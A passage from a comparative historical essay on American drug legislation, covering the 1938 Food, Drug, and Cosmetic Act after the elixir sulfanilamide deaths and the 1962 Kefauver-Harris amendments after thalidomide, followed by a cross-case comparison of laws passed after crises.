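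The chairmen of the two agriculture committees declined to take up the draft. Royal Copeland, a New York Democrat and physician who had once run New York City's health department, introduced it in the Senate on 12 June 1933. He later admitted that he had not read all of it. The bill extended federal control to cosmetics, medical devices and the advertising of all these products. It banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, and it made the general agreement of medical opinion the standard for judging claims about a medicine. A medicine's label would have to disclose its formula and, if it only relieved a disease, state that it was not a cure.

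### Five years of concessions

Makers of patent medicines, the branded remedies sold directly to the public, had the most to lose from the bill. They and their allies said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Newspapers and magazines feared for their advertising income, partly because the bill let the agriculture secretary set official quality grades for food, which might make brand names less valuable. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, when there was a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Apple growers wanted to stop the secretary from setting binding limits on the lead and arsenic their sprays left on fruit.

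Few of these opponents tried to prevent a law altogether. According to Cavers, they feared that an outright victory would make customers suspicious and lead to another campaign, so they aimed for a mild law that the public would accept. Industry lawyers wrote several rival drafts, and Copeland made concessions partly to keep senators from switching to one of them. Consumers Research, a campaign group on the other side, attacked the bill as too weak and demanded that Copeland step down as chairman of the hearings because he gave health talks on radio programmes that advertised yeast. Women's organisations were the bill's most persistent supporters.

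Lehnhard counts four major revisions, which matches the number of later bills that Cavers describes.

| Version | Main losses since the previous version |
|---|---|
| S. 2000, January 1934 | Amounts of ingredients on medicine labels; a voluntary inspection service for producers |
| S. 2800, early 1934 | Multiple quality grades for food; the remaining list of ingredients on most patent medicines |
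| S. 5, 1935 | The statement that a medicine is not a cure; on its way through the Senate, much of the power to seize misbranded goods |
| S. 5, 1937 | The test of curative claims against medical opinion |

Copeland restored some of what had been cut. The bill that the Senate passed in 1935 again required medicine labels to list active ingredients, and the 1937 version also required the amounts of 19 especially risky ones. Dropping the food grades also won the support of many publishers.

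The dispute over seizures was harder to settle. The FDA acted most effectively against a dangerous or fraudulent product by seizing it in many places at once, which forced the manufacturer to defend it in a string of distant courts. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed allowing only one seizure of a misbranded product unless it was "imminently dangerous to health". The Senate agreed by 44 votes to 29. The exception would not have covered a product like Banbar, which was harmless in itself but deadly when taken in place of insulin.

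The dispute over who would regulate advertising caused the longest delay. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed false advertising and did not want to share the work. Patent-medicine makers preferred the FTC because it could do little more than order an advertiser to stop. By June 1936 both houses had passed versions of the bill, but the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have given the FDA control of advertising that affected health. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, told the House that in 23 years he had seen nobody lobby harder on any bill than the members of the FTC. The Senate passed the next version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the poisonings began.

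### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted the drug as a liquid. As Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the published studies that linked the solvent to kidney damage.

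Pharmacies sold the product both with and without prescriptions, according to TIME's *Medicine Fatal Remedy*. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who died of kidney failure after one to three weeks of severe pain. The American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, on 11 October, identified the solvent as the poison and warned the public. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the product. With help from state and local officials, they recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed.

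Less than six gallons had therefore caused all the deaths. Lehnhard gives the number as 107, while The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives 105, including 34 children. Cavers, writing within months of the Act, knew of at least 73 and perhaps more than 90.

Selling an untested poison as a medicine broke no federal law. The FDA made 25 seizures for misbranding, because an "elixir" was by definition a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. Ballentine points out that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. Campbell complained that he had to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said there had been no error in manufacture and that he did not feel responsible.

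The stalled bill would have given the FDA proper grounds to seize the elixir, which was dangerous when taken as directed, but someone would still have had to notice the danger first. Cavers thought it quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had passed the original 1933 bill. A ban on dangerous drugs might have made the company more careful, but Watkins seems not to have suspected the solvent.

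### The clause that the disaster added

In mid-November both houses asked the agriculture secretary for an account of the deaths, which was published as *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938). FDA officials used the occasion to argue for a "governmental licensing system" for new drugs, according to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*. Before the year ended, Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073. It would have banned the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe unless the seller held an official finding that it was "not unsafe for use". Virgil Chapman, the Kentucky Democrat who had led the House hearings of 1935, introduced a fuller version. The House committee added Chapman's text to the main bill with minor changes, and it became section 505 of the Act.

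The section applied to a "new drug", which meant one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label. A drug that had passed its safety tests but had not yet been used widely or for long also counted as new. The manufacturer had to send the government full reports of its safety investigations, details of the drug's components and composition, a description of how it made the drug, the proposed label and any samples the government required. Researchers could receive unapproved drugs for experiments.

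The government then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180 days from the date of filing. If it issued no refusal in that time, the company could start selling. This rule was softer than Copeland's bill, which had required a positive finding from the secretary. Approval by default protected companies from delays at the agency, but an overworked FDA could let a dangerous drug through by missing a deadline. The secretary could later suspend the approval if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

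The secretary could refuse an application only after holding a hearing and finding that the tests were inadequate, the results did not show that the drug was safe, the manufacturing was unreliable, or there was too little information to judge. A company with no evidence could therefore no longer win just because the government had none either. A company could appeal a refusal to a federal court, but the court had to accept the secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

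The rule did not apply to drugs already on the market for the same uses, which the FDA still had to prove dangerous. It also did not require proof that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962.

None of the five main bills seems to have contained such a rule before the poisonings. Cavers traces each of the Act's other drug provisions through the earlier versions, usually back to 1933, but traces this one only to the separate bills of Copeland and Chapman. He had helped write the first bill, under instructions that ruled out general licensing. Its closest provision was an emergency permit system for food makers, meant for products such as crabmeat and oysters that bacteria might contaminate during packing. So the drafters knew how to require permission in advance but had not proposed it for medicines.

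Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who drafted later amendments to the Act, said in an interview (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974) that the new-drug section "came in almost accidentally". His account is weaker evidence than Cavers's because he had no part in the 1938 Act and knew its history from a printed collection of documents. "Accidentally" also describes the section's timing, which depended on unplanned poisonings, better than its content. Copeland, Chapman and the FDA chose to respond with a general rule for new drugs when they could have asked for a ban on one solvent.

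### Whether the Act needed the disaster

FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the public outcry with reshaping the drug provisions and pushing the bill through Congress. The evidence that it reshaped the drug provisions is much stronger. By October 1937 the Senate had passed a version of the bill twice and the House once, and Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that some law would pass. The advertising dispute ended in March 1938, when the Senate accepted a separate bill that left advertising to the FTC. The FTC's allies in the House had begun that effort before the elixir killed anyone.

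The other opponents also persisted after the deaths. In the spring of 1938 the apple growers persuaded a House committee to add a clause letting any federal district court suspend a regulation nationwide. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, said he would rather keep the old law than accept this. The House still passed the bill with the clause on 1 June, but negotiations with the Senate left the clause much weaker. Without the poisonings, Congress would probably still have passed a food and drug law within a year or two, perhaps with tighter limits on seizures.

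The new-drug rule might have become law even without the prepared draft. The Senate passed Copeland's separate bill without debate on 5 May 1938, while the main bill was still awaiting a House vote. But on its own, the rule would have left cosmetics and medical devices unregulated and old drugs under the law of 1906. The main bill supplied the ban on dangerous drugs of any age, compulsory warnings and directions for use, factory inspections and heavier penalties. Part of the new rule's wording also came from the main bill, whose 1933 text already made a drug's safety depend on the conditions of use on its label.

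Friedman's claim about ideas lying around therefore fits most of the Act but not its most important clause, which was devised during the crisis. The prepared draft had no such clause because its drafters in 1933 had instructions to keep the existing system of enforcement. Officials also devised the most important provision of the March 1933 banking law during the crisis, but they had a precedent from 1908 and only a few days, while Congress had eight months for the 1938 Act.

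## Medicines: the drug amendments of 1962 after thalidomide

Unlike the safety rule of 1938, the next major change in American drug law did not deal directly with the disaster that led to it. In July 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of other countries, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, and that one reviewer at the FDA had kept it off the American market. President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments on 10 October, 87 days after the *Washington Post* published her story. Their main reform required companies to prove that a new drug works, a proposal that was more than a year old and had little to do with thalidomide.

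### A price inquiry and two drafts

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly. In late 1959, after investigating prices in the steel industry, he turned to prescription drugs. He and his chief economist, John Blair, believed that a few large companies used patents and brand names to keep drug prices high. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced S. 1552, a bill meant mainly to lower them.

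A patent normally gave a drug company 17 years without competition. S. 1552 would have cut that to three, after which the company would have had to license the drug to any qualified manufacturer for an 8 percent royalty. The bill would also have stopped companies from getting a new patent by slightly altering a molecule or combining two old drugs, unless the health secretary found that the new version had significantly greater therapeutic value.

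The bill's other provisions covered proof of efficacy, federal licences for manufacturers, and the use of generic names, which any maker of a drug can use. These provisions also had an economic purpose, since doctors would be more willing to prescribe cheap drugs by their generic names if they could trust the small firms making them.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which now included the FDA, was preparing its own bill. Theodore Ellenbogen, the department's lawyer for food and drug legislation, wrote it. The bill covered efficacy, factory inspection and drug names, along with food, cosmetics, medical devices and the control of barbiturates and amphetamines, but it did not address drug patents.

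Ellenbogen thought Kefauver's test for new patents would not work. He told the National Library of Medicine that a patent covers a chemical compound, not a drug as such, so a lawyer could avoid the test by describing some other use for the compound. He also feared that shorter patents would discourage research. The president's Council of Economic Advisers was more sympathetic to compulsory licensing, but it refused to let HEW quote it. HEW told Congress that it supported Kefauver's aims but did not feel equipped to judge these provisions.

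Kennedy was willing to bargain over the patent provisions. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), Cohen, HEW's assistant secretary for legislation, recalls the president telling him to work out a compromise with Kefauver, perhaps with a different royalty or an eight-year patent. Cohen replied that a deal with Kefauver would not win one more vote and that he would not make one unless Kennedy ordered him to, which Kennedy did not do. By April 1962 a separate subcommittee on patents had recommended removing most of the patent provisions, and the full Judiciary Committee later removed the rest.

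Kefauver also lobbied the White House hard not to submit a rival bill. Under the resulting arrangement, which Ellenbogen calls unprecedented, S. 1552 remained the only drug bill in the Senate, while HEW sent its own text only to the House, where Oren Harris of Arkansas introduced it in May 1962. The covering letter described the text as language Harris had requested, so the administration officially had no bill. This kept two ready drafts from competing in the same chamber, but it also left HEW free to bargain away parts of Kefauver's bill.

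### Who first proposed proof of efficacy

Officials later disagreed about who deserved credit for the efficacy requirement. Ellenbogen says HEW was considering it before Kefauver proposed any drug legislation. He says the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, and HEW's secretary, Arthur Flemming, raised the idea at Kefauver's hearings in 1960, before the rest of the administration had approved it, and that Kefauver took it from them. Yet the draft bill Flemming sent to Congress on 1 July 1960 did not include it. Flemming expected to decide about efficacy within days and did not want to delay the rest of the bill. Ellenbogen believes he had not yet drafted anything on the subject.

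In the National Library of Medicine's *Winton Rankin* (1974), Rankin, an assistant commissioner of the FDA, recalls that Kefauver and Blair came to Larrick's office before the senator had introduced any bill and asked what the FDA would like in it. Larrick listed several proposals. His staff helped politely but did not believe Kefauver would get a law passed. The FDA recommended an efficacy requirement against the advice of some of its own doctors, who doubted that a government agency could judge whether a drug worked. Cohen says that HEW favoured the requirement "right from the beginning", but he was away from the department from 1955 until January 1961.

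Officials were therefore probably the first to suggest the requirement to Congress, but Kefauver put it in S. 1552 more than a year before HEW's version reached the House. The witnesses also differ over whether he hurried the department. Ellenbogen at first denied it, although one of his memos described the 1960 bill as a "crash" effort. Rankin recalls a considerable rush to get an administration bill to Congress before Kefauver's could pass, and agrees that the hearings "woke up" the FDA. Rankin's account is more convincing on this point because it reflects poorly on his own agency.

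### The June meeting

By late May 1962 S. 1552 was stuck in the Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, James Eastland of Mississippi, was willing to release a bill that the drug industry would not fight. According to the National Library of Medicine's interview with Cohen, Eastland told him that he would accept any agreement Cohen reached with the people in the next room. The two who mattered were Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the manufacturers, and Peter Chumbris, who worked for the committee's Republicans. Cohen saw nothing improper in this, because the industry's allies on the committee would have consulted Cutler anyway and it was quicker to talk to him directly.

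Cohen then sent Ellenbogen and his own assistant, Jerry Sonosky, to settle the details on Friday 8 June. Nobody represented Kefauver. Ellenbogen says he asked for someone from the senator's side to attend and that Eastland refused. Cohen says this was because everyone already knew what Kefauver and Blair wanted and expected them to concede nothing.

The manufacturers were ready to accept some form of efficacy rule. Kefauver's hearings had damaged their reputation, and they wanted a law that would end the controversy. They disagreed with HEW about how strong the rule should be.

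| | S. 1552, April 1961 | HEW's text for the House, May 1962 | Senate text, June 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Compulsory licences after three years; limits on patents for modified drugs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Efficacy | Proof for new drugs, with no transition for those already approved | Proof for new drugs, with a transition | "Substantial evidence"; approved drugs exempt while their labels stayed the same |
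| Approval | Only by a decision of the government | Only by a decision of the government | By default if the government took no step within 90 to 180 days |
| Factories | Federal licences for makers of prescription drugs | Binding standards of good manufacturing practice; wider inspection | Good manufacturing practice without express power to set binding standards; registration and an inspection every two years |

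Ellenbogen was uneasy about his department's position on efficacy. He thought of the doctors who had laughed at Louis Pasteur, and worried that a strict rule would keep a good drug from patients whenever experts disagreed. He therefore did not entirely regret the industry's proposal of "substantial evidence", although the term seemed weak without a definition.

Drug names caused less argument in these talks than inside the government. Kefauver wanted HEW to choose a single generic name for every drug and labels to print it as large as the brand name. Rankin admits the FDA thought this "a bunch of hog-wash", because it had never considered prices its business. Ellenbogen saw more merit in the idea after he read the expert testimony and telephoned one of the witnesses. He put both proposals in HEW's bill, but allowed the department to choose names rather than requiring it to, as Kefauver had.

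The committee at first adopted a broader inspection clause than HEW had expected. It let the FDA inspect factories making food, cosmetics and medical devices as well as drugs. Chumbris asked Ellenbogen whether the clause was meant to cover food, and Ellenbogen said that it was and that it should. Chumbris then whispered to Everett Dirksen, the senior Republican, who had the clause limited to prescription drugs.

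Kefauver learned of the deal on 11 June, when Dirksen presented 12 amendments to the committee. He telephoned Cohen, who said he knew nothing about them, and then went to the Senate floor to denounce the "secret meeting". Later that month Ribicoff, who had succeeded Flemming as secretary, told a House committee that HEW did not support the amendments, but Cohen said in his interview that HEW did support them. Ellenbogen insists that he and Sonosky never agreed to the amendments, but only thought them better than the existing law. Most likely the negotiators accepted the text as the best they could get from the Senate, hoped to strengthen it in the House, and disowned it once Kefauver had made it embarrassing.

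### How thalidomide reached the front page

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, many with shortened or missing limbs.

Thalidomide's American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier, reviewed the application and found the evidence of safety poor. Under the 1938 Act, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days if the government did nothing. Kelsey repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, and asked about reports of nerve damage in British patients. Merrell gave up in March 1962. Rankin recalls that the company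 put her under "terrific pressure", and that industry representatives were in the halls of the FDA's medical bureau day after day.

The news from Europe had little effect on Congress at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had investigated the birth defects in Germany, described them to a House subcommittee in May 1962, but few newspapers covered her testimony. Kefauver's staff then gave Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, which printed it on 15 July. The disaster was months old by the time it became a focusing event, and the people who brought it to public notice already had a bill in Congress. Even so, four days after the story appeared, the Judiciary Committee sent its weakened version of the bill to the full Senate.

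It then emerged that Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients had taken them, many without knowing the drug was experimental. At least 17 affected children were born in the United States, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. The FDA asked the Justice Department to prosecute Merrell, but the department declined. According to the National Library of Medicine's interview with Rankin, one reason was that government lawyers thought the rules on experimental drugs were too vague to support a case.

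On 3 August Kennedy asked Eastland to strengthen the bill and enclosed amendments, most of which Ellenbogen had drafted. The committee took the bill back and negotiated again, this time with Blair present. The Senate passed the new version 78 to 0 on 23 August, and in the debate Kefauver praised colleagues he had denounced in June. The House passed its own version without a dissenting vote in September.

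### What Congress dropped, kept and added

The Act left out most of Kefauver's programme on prices. It did not shorten patents, require companies to license them or restrict new patents for modified drugs. The modest measures that remained required labels to print the generic name at least half as large as the brand name, and let HEW choose a drug's generic name when that was necessary or desirable. The Act also moved control of prescription drug advertising to HEW from the Federal Trade Commission, which had fought hard for it in the 1930s. It required advertisements to summarise a drug's side effects.

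The Act also left out federal licensing of manufacturers. Some FDA officials liked the idea, but the agency declined to support it after its lawyer, William Goodrich, argued that officials would never use a penalty as drastic as closing a company. He remembered a licensed manufacturer of animal medicines that had concealed the deaths of two hogs in its research, and nobody had been willing to close it for that. The Act instead treated any drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, which let the government seize the product and prosecute the firm. Cohen had read the history of the 1938 Act, looking for something that would still matter in 20 or 30 years, and he considered this the most valuable provision he worked on.

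The Act kept the requirement for proof of efficacy and made it stronger than in the June text. Congress kept the industry's phrase "substantial evidence" but defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Ellenbogen had worried that the phrase was too weak, but with this definition it became the legal basis for requiring controlled clinical trials. The Act also gave the government 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, and a drug was no longer approved by default if the government missed that deadline.

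The scandal contributed most clearly to the rules for trials. The government could now require a company to report its animal tests before giving a drug to people, and to keep records of what happened to those people. Senator Jacob Javits of New York pressed for a duty to tell patients that a drug was experimental. The final text required doctors to obtain consent unless they thought this was not feasible or, in their professional judgement, against the patient's interests. That exception was wide, but the 1938 Act had contained no provision on consent.

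Some of these changes did not need a new law. The FDA proposed stricter trial rules under its existing powers in August 1962, while the bill was still before Congress. Doctors and manufacturers objected strongly, and the Act removed any doubt about the agency's authority.

### Why a scandal about safety produced a rule on efficacy

Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof of efficacy alone would not have kept it out of the United States. The 1938 Act kept it out by letting Kelsey reject poor evidence of safety. But the Act had two weaknesses. It approved drugs by default after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. It also left the use of experimental drugs almost uncontrolled. A law written only in response to the scandal could have corrected both weaknesses in a few pages.

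Rankin says the thalidomide episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all" but got the efficacy provision passed. The simplest explanation is that the provision was already in every text before Congress. In June the manufacturers had accepted it in principle and won concessions on how it would work. After July few senators wanted to defend those concessions. Cohen similarly said that Congress could have passed a bill that merely opposed thalidomide, and that the earlier negotiations settled what else the bill would contain.

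Safety and effectiveness are also less separate than the statute makes them look. No drug is entirely safe, and a serious risk is worth taking only if the drug does some good. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) shows that FDA reviewers were already asking about effectiveness in the 1950s for this reason. The Act gave legal backing to their practice, which companies could previously have challenged.

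Accounts differ on what would have passed without thalidomide. Richard McFadyen, the historian who conducted the three interviews, thought there would probably have been no law. Rankin gives more credit to Kefauver's hearings and would have expected a weaker law in the late 1960s without them. Ellenbogen's evidence suggests that something like the June text could have passed within a year or two, since Eastland, Dirksen and the manufacturers all wanted some kind of bill. If so, the scandal mattered most for the details: a definition of evidence, an end to default approval, and the treatment of drugs already on the market.

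### The review of older drugs

Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA had approved thousands of drugs on evidence of safety alone. S. 1552 as Kefauver introduced it would have made it illegal to sell them until each had passed the new test of effectiveness, which Ellenbogen attributes to poor drafting. But under the June text, a useless drug could have stayed on sale indefinitely with its old label unless the government proved in court that the label was false. The final Act gave companies two years, after which the FDA could withdraw approval from any of these drugs that lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness.

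The FDA had too few doctors to review all the drugs, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's 30 panels of specialists used published research, FDA files and material from manufacturers to rate each claim on a drug's label from effective to ineffective. The FDA then had to act on the ratings, and some companies went to court. Upjohn fought to keep selling Panalba, a profitable combination of two antibiotics that the reviewers considered no better than its ingredients used separately. The company lost in 1970, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's standard of evidence.

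By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in the review effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. "Not effective" meant that nobody had produced adequate evidence, so some of the rejected drugs may have helped patients. Still, nearly a third of the products failed the test, and the June text would have exempted almost all of them from it.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

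The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the Act in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient new to the US market. They averaged about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the Act, he projected forward the pre-1962 relationship between market size and the number of new drugs. This projection gave roughly as many new drugs as before, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

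Peltzman then compared the Act's costs and benefits. He reasoned that if the Act had protected patients from many useless drugs, sales of new drugs before 1962 should have dropped as doctors discovered which ones did not work, and such drops should have been less common afterwards. He found little difference between the two periods. He concluded that doctors had already been avoiding most ineffective drugs, and that the Act cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

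Critics questioned both parts of his argument. The number of new drugs had peaked in 1959 and was already falling before Congress acted, which a projection from market size does not explain. FDA officials replied that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones and that the number of important advances had changed much less. In a 1975 comment, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed whether sales figures could show how much good a drug did. The objection is serious because doctors choose the drugs, patients pay for them, and Kefauver's hearings had shown that much of what doctors knew came from misleading advertising. The results of the academy's review also fit poorly with the idea that the market had already removed most ineffective drugs, though a count of products does not show how widely doctors prescribed them.

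A better test compares the United States with a country that did not pass the same law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas made this comparison in 1978 with Britain, which tightened safety checks after thalidomide but did not require proof of efficacy until the 1970s. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was therefore making discovery harder in both countries, but the larger American fall suggests that the law also had a substantial effect. The Act probably reduced the number of new drugs, as Peltzman argued, but he was probably wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

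Doctors remained divided about the requirement. In March 1974 Ellenbogen told the National Library of Medicine he had just read in a newspaper that the American Medical Association wanted it repealed. A month earlier Rankin had called the requirement a landmark, though his medical staff had advised against it, and said experience had shown that the government could obtain the proof it asked for.

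## What decided whether the prepared draft won

A prepared draft can win without fitting the crisis closely. In 1962 a scandal about the safety of one drug led Congress to require proof that new drugs work. But having a text ready was not enough in 1945, when the War Department's nearly finished bill lost to one that nobody had started writing on the day Hiroshima was bombed. Support from factions that usually oppose each other, and an existing institution able to carry the draft through, may explain which drafts won.

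### The cases compared

The third column shows how much support each draft had on the day of the shock, because support that appeared only in the final vote cannot explain the outcome.

| Law | Draft, and its age at the shock | Support across factions at the shock | Time to enactment | Kept from the draft | Added after the shock | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Act, 1958 | Curtis's plan, 11 months | Congress and the White House; military terms still open | 124 days from the Las Vegas collision | One agency for civil and military airspace | Military role and emergency exception | Aviation taxes raised, 1970 |
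| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | War Department bill, about 2 months; it lost | Leaders of the wartime programme only | 360 days from Hiroshima | Strong single commission, specialist advisers | Full-time civilian commissioners; "restricted data" | Rewritten in 1954 |
| Chernobyl treaties, 1986 | IAEA guidelines, 1 to 2 years | Experts from East and West; many governments against a treaty | 153 days from the explosion to adoption | Threshold for warnings; terms for assistance | Duty to warn every affected state | Separate convention on reactor safety, 1994 |
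| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | Awalt and Wyatt's drafts, one from early 1933 and one undated | Little known outside government | 23 days from Michigan's bank closure | Two of five titles | Emergency currency | Loans to state banks, 15 days later |
| Banking Act, 1933 | Glass's bill, 13 months | The Senate had passed it once; bankers objected | 122 days from Michigan's bank closure | Separation of commercial and investment banking | Deposit insurance | Separation largely abandoned by 1999 |
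| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Sarbanes's bill, one week after committee approval | Six of ten committee Republicans | 35 days from WorldCom's disclosure | Nearly everything | Ban on executive loans; longer prison terms | Lighter rules for small companies, 2007–10 |
| Bank rescue, 2008 | Treasury memo, 5 months | None sought | 18 days from Lehman's bankruptcy | Purchase of bad assets | Oversight, instalments, tax breaks | Switch to bank shares within days |
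| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Warren's article, about a year | Little | 674 days from Lehman's bankruptcy | A separate consumer regulator | Volcker rule | Volcker rule relaxed, 2018–20 |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Officials' bill, over 4 years | Women's organisations; industry wanted a milder law | 257 days from the first reports of deaths | Ban on dangerous drugs; control of cosmetics and devices | Proof of safety before sale | Proof of efficacy, 1962 |
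| Drug amendments, 1962 | Kefauver's bill, 15 months | Manufacturers accepted a weak efficacy rule | 87 days from the *Washington Post* story | Proof of efficacy | Rules for trials; consent | Review of older drugs from 1966 |

The ranking by speed depends on the starting event. Sarbanes-Oxley is the third fastest of the ten when measured from WorldCom's disclosure, but the seventh fastest when measured from Enron's bankruptcy.

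Congress wrote some of the additions in response to the crises themselves, including the safety rule of 1938, the emergency currency of 1933 and the trial rules of 1962. Others, such as deposit insurance, the military's emergency exception and the tax breaks of 2008, served more to win somebody's consent.

### Testing the four explanations

Having a draft ready mattered most in 2002, when Sarbanes's bill left committee just in time to displace Oxley's weaker one. The War Department's bill is the strongest evidence against the importance of readiness.

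Older or more complete drafts did not become law faster either. The food and drug bill had been before Congress for more than four years and still took another 257 days. The two fastest laws started with much less text, a memo in 2008 and two of five titles in March 1933. In both cases banks were failing or already shut, and each day's delay did damage that members could see, so Congress accepted provisions that officials had written within days. The Army, by contrast, could keep running the atomic programme for as long as Congress debated. The harm from waiting seems to predict speed better than anything about the draft.

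The 1962 amendments are the best evidence that cross-faction endorsement mattered, because we can compare provisions within the same bill. The scandal strengthened the efficacy rule, which manufacturers had already accepted in principle, but did not revive the patent clauses, which they had opposed. Dodd-Frank is the main evidence against this explanation, because it passed with hardly any Republican support. A party with enough votes does not need its opponents' endorsement, although it may have to make large concessions to secure the last few votes.

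Endorsement probably has more to do with how much of a draft survives. Curtis's plan, Sarbanes's bill and the IAEA guidelines all had some support from both sides when the shock came, and most of their substance became law. Glass had to accept deposit insurance, Kefauver lost his programme on prices, and Congress altered Warren's agency considerably. Some of this may be circular, however, because sponsors often win endorsements by removing whatever their opponents dislike. An endorsed draft may then survive partly because its contentious parts are already gone.

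The Chernobyl treaties are the clearest success for an existing institution, since both sides of the Cold War already belonged to the IAEA. The think tank Chatham House studied government responses to three later crises and likewise concludes that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. One of its examples is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The attack led to reforms in Britain but very little international regulation, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

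The IAEA, however, could not overcome governments' objections to binding rules on reactor safety. Institutions can also obstruct a draft, as the Federal Trade Commission did in the 1930s. An agency with its own powers may make a law seem less urgent, as the FAA perhaps did when it restricted helicopter flights after the Washington collision.

The draft fitted the event most closely in 1958, when Curtis's plan for a single system of control addressed collisions between military and civil aircraft. The 1962 amendments are the strongest evidence against the idea that fit decided whether a draft won. After the Washington collision, a proposal that closely fitted the accident still stalled.

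When the draft fit the crisis poorly, as in 1938 and 1962, Congress added to it instead of abandoning it. On this evidence, a poor fit makes additions more likely but does little to prevent passage.

### Why some of the laws lasted

None of the four explanations accounts well for why some reforms lasted longer than others. Deposit insurance, which Glass opposed, has outlasted his separation of commercial from investment banking. The accounting oversight board came under threat in 2025, even though Congress had voted almost unanimously to create it.

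A better predictor may be whether an organised group benefits from keeping the law. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) argues that laws create their own supporters. Banks that have spent heavily on compliance have less reason to seek repeal, because the same costs deter new competitors. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, saying that regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business". Deposit insurance fits this account, since small banks and their customers both gain from it. The consumer bureau mainly helps borrowers, who are scattered and poorly organised, and it has had a much harder time.

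A new kind of agency also faces a legal risk. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven major American laws from 1913 to 2020, notes that the Supreme Court has found the designs of three agencies that Congress created in a crisis too novel to be constitutional: the consumer bureau, the accounting oversight board and the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The article criticises the Court's reasoning because Congress routinely invents new structures to hold a temporary coalition together. If it is right, the compromise that gets a law passed may also make the law easier to challenge. In these three cases, the Court only weakened protections against dismissal and left the agencies in place.

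Evidence conflicts on whether financial rules loosen once a crisis is over. Romano counted restrictive words such as "shall" and "must" in federal banking regulations from 1915 to 2015. The count rose for most of the century, with only a few short dips, which contradicts Coffee's view that banking regulation repeatedly tightens and then loosens. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, examined ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century and found that governments' policies were consistently pro-cyclical, looser in good times and tighter after a crash.

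Both findings can be true, because a government can keep a rule but enforce it less, as happened at the consumer bureau in 2025. Romano recognises that a word count misses weak enforcement, but she thinks the count is at least as likely to understate regulation, because bank regulators also impose new requirements through individual enforcement cases.

### Shocks that produced no comparable law

Long-Term Capital Management, one of the largest hedge funds, nearly collapsed in September 1998. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients. This one had borrowed enormous sums and held many derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would spread to other firms, so it brought together a group of banks that put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

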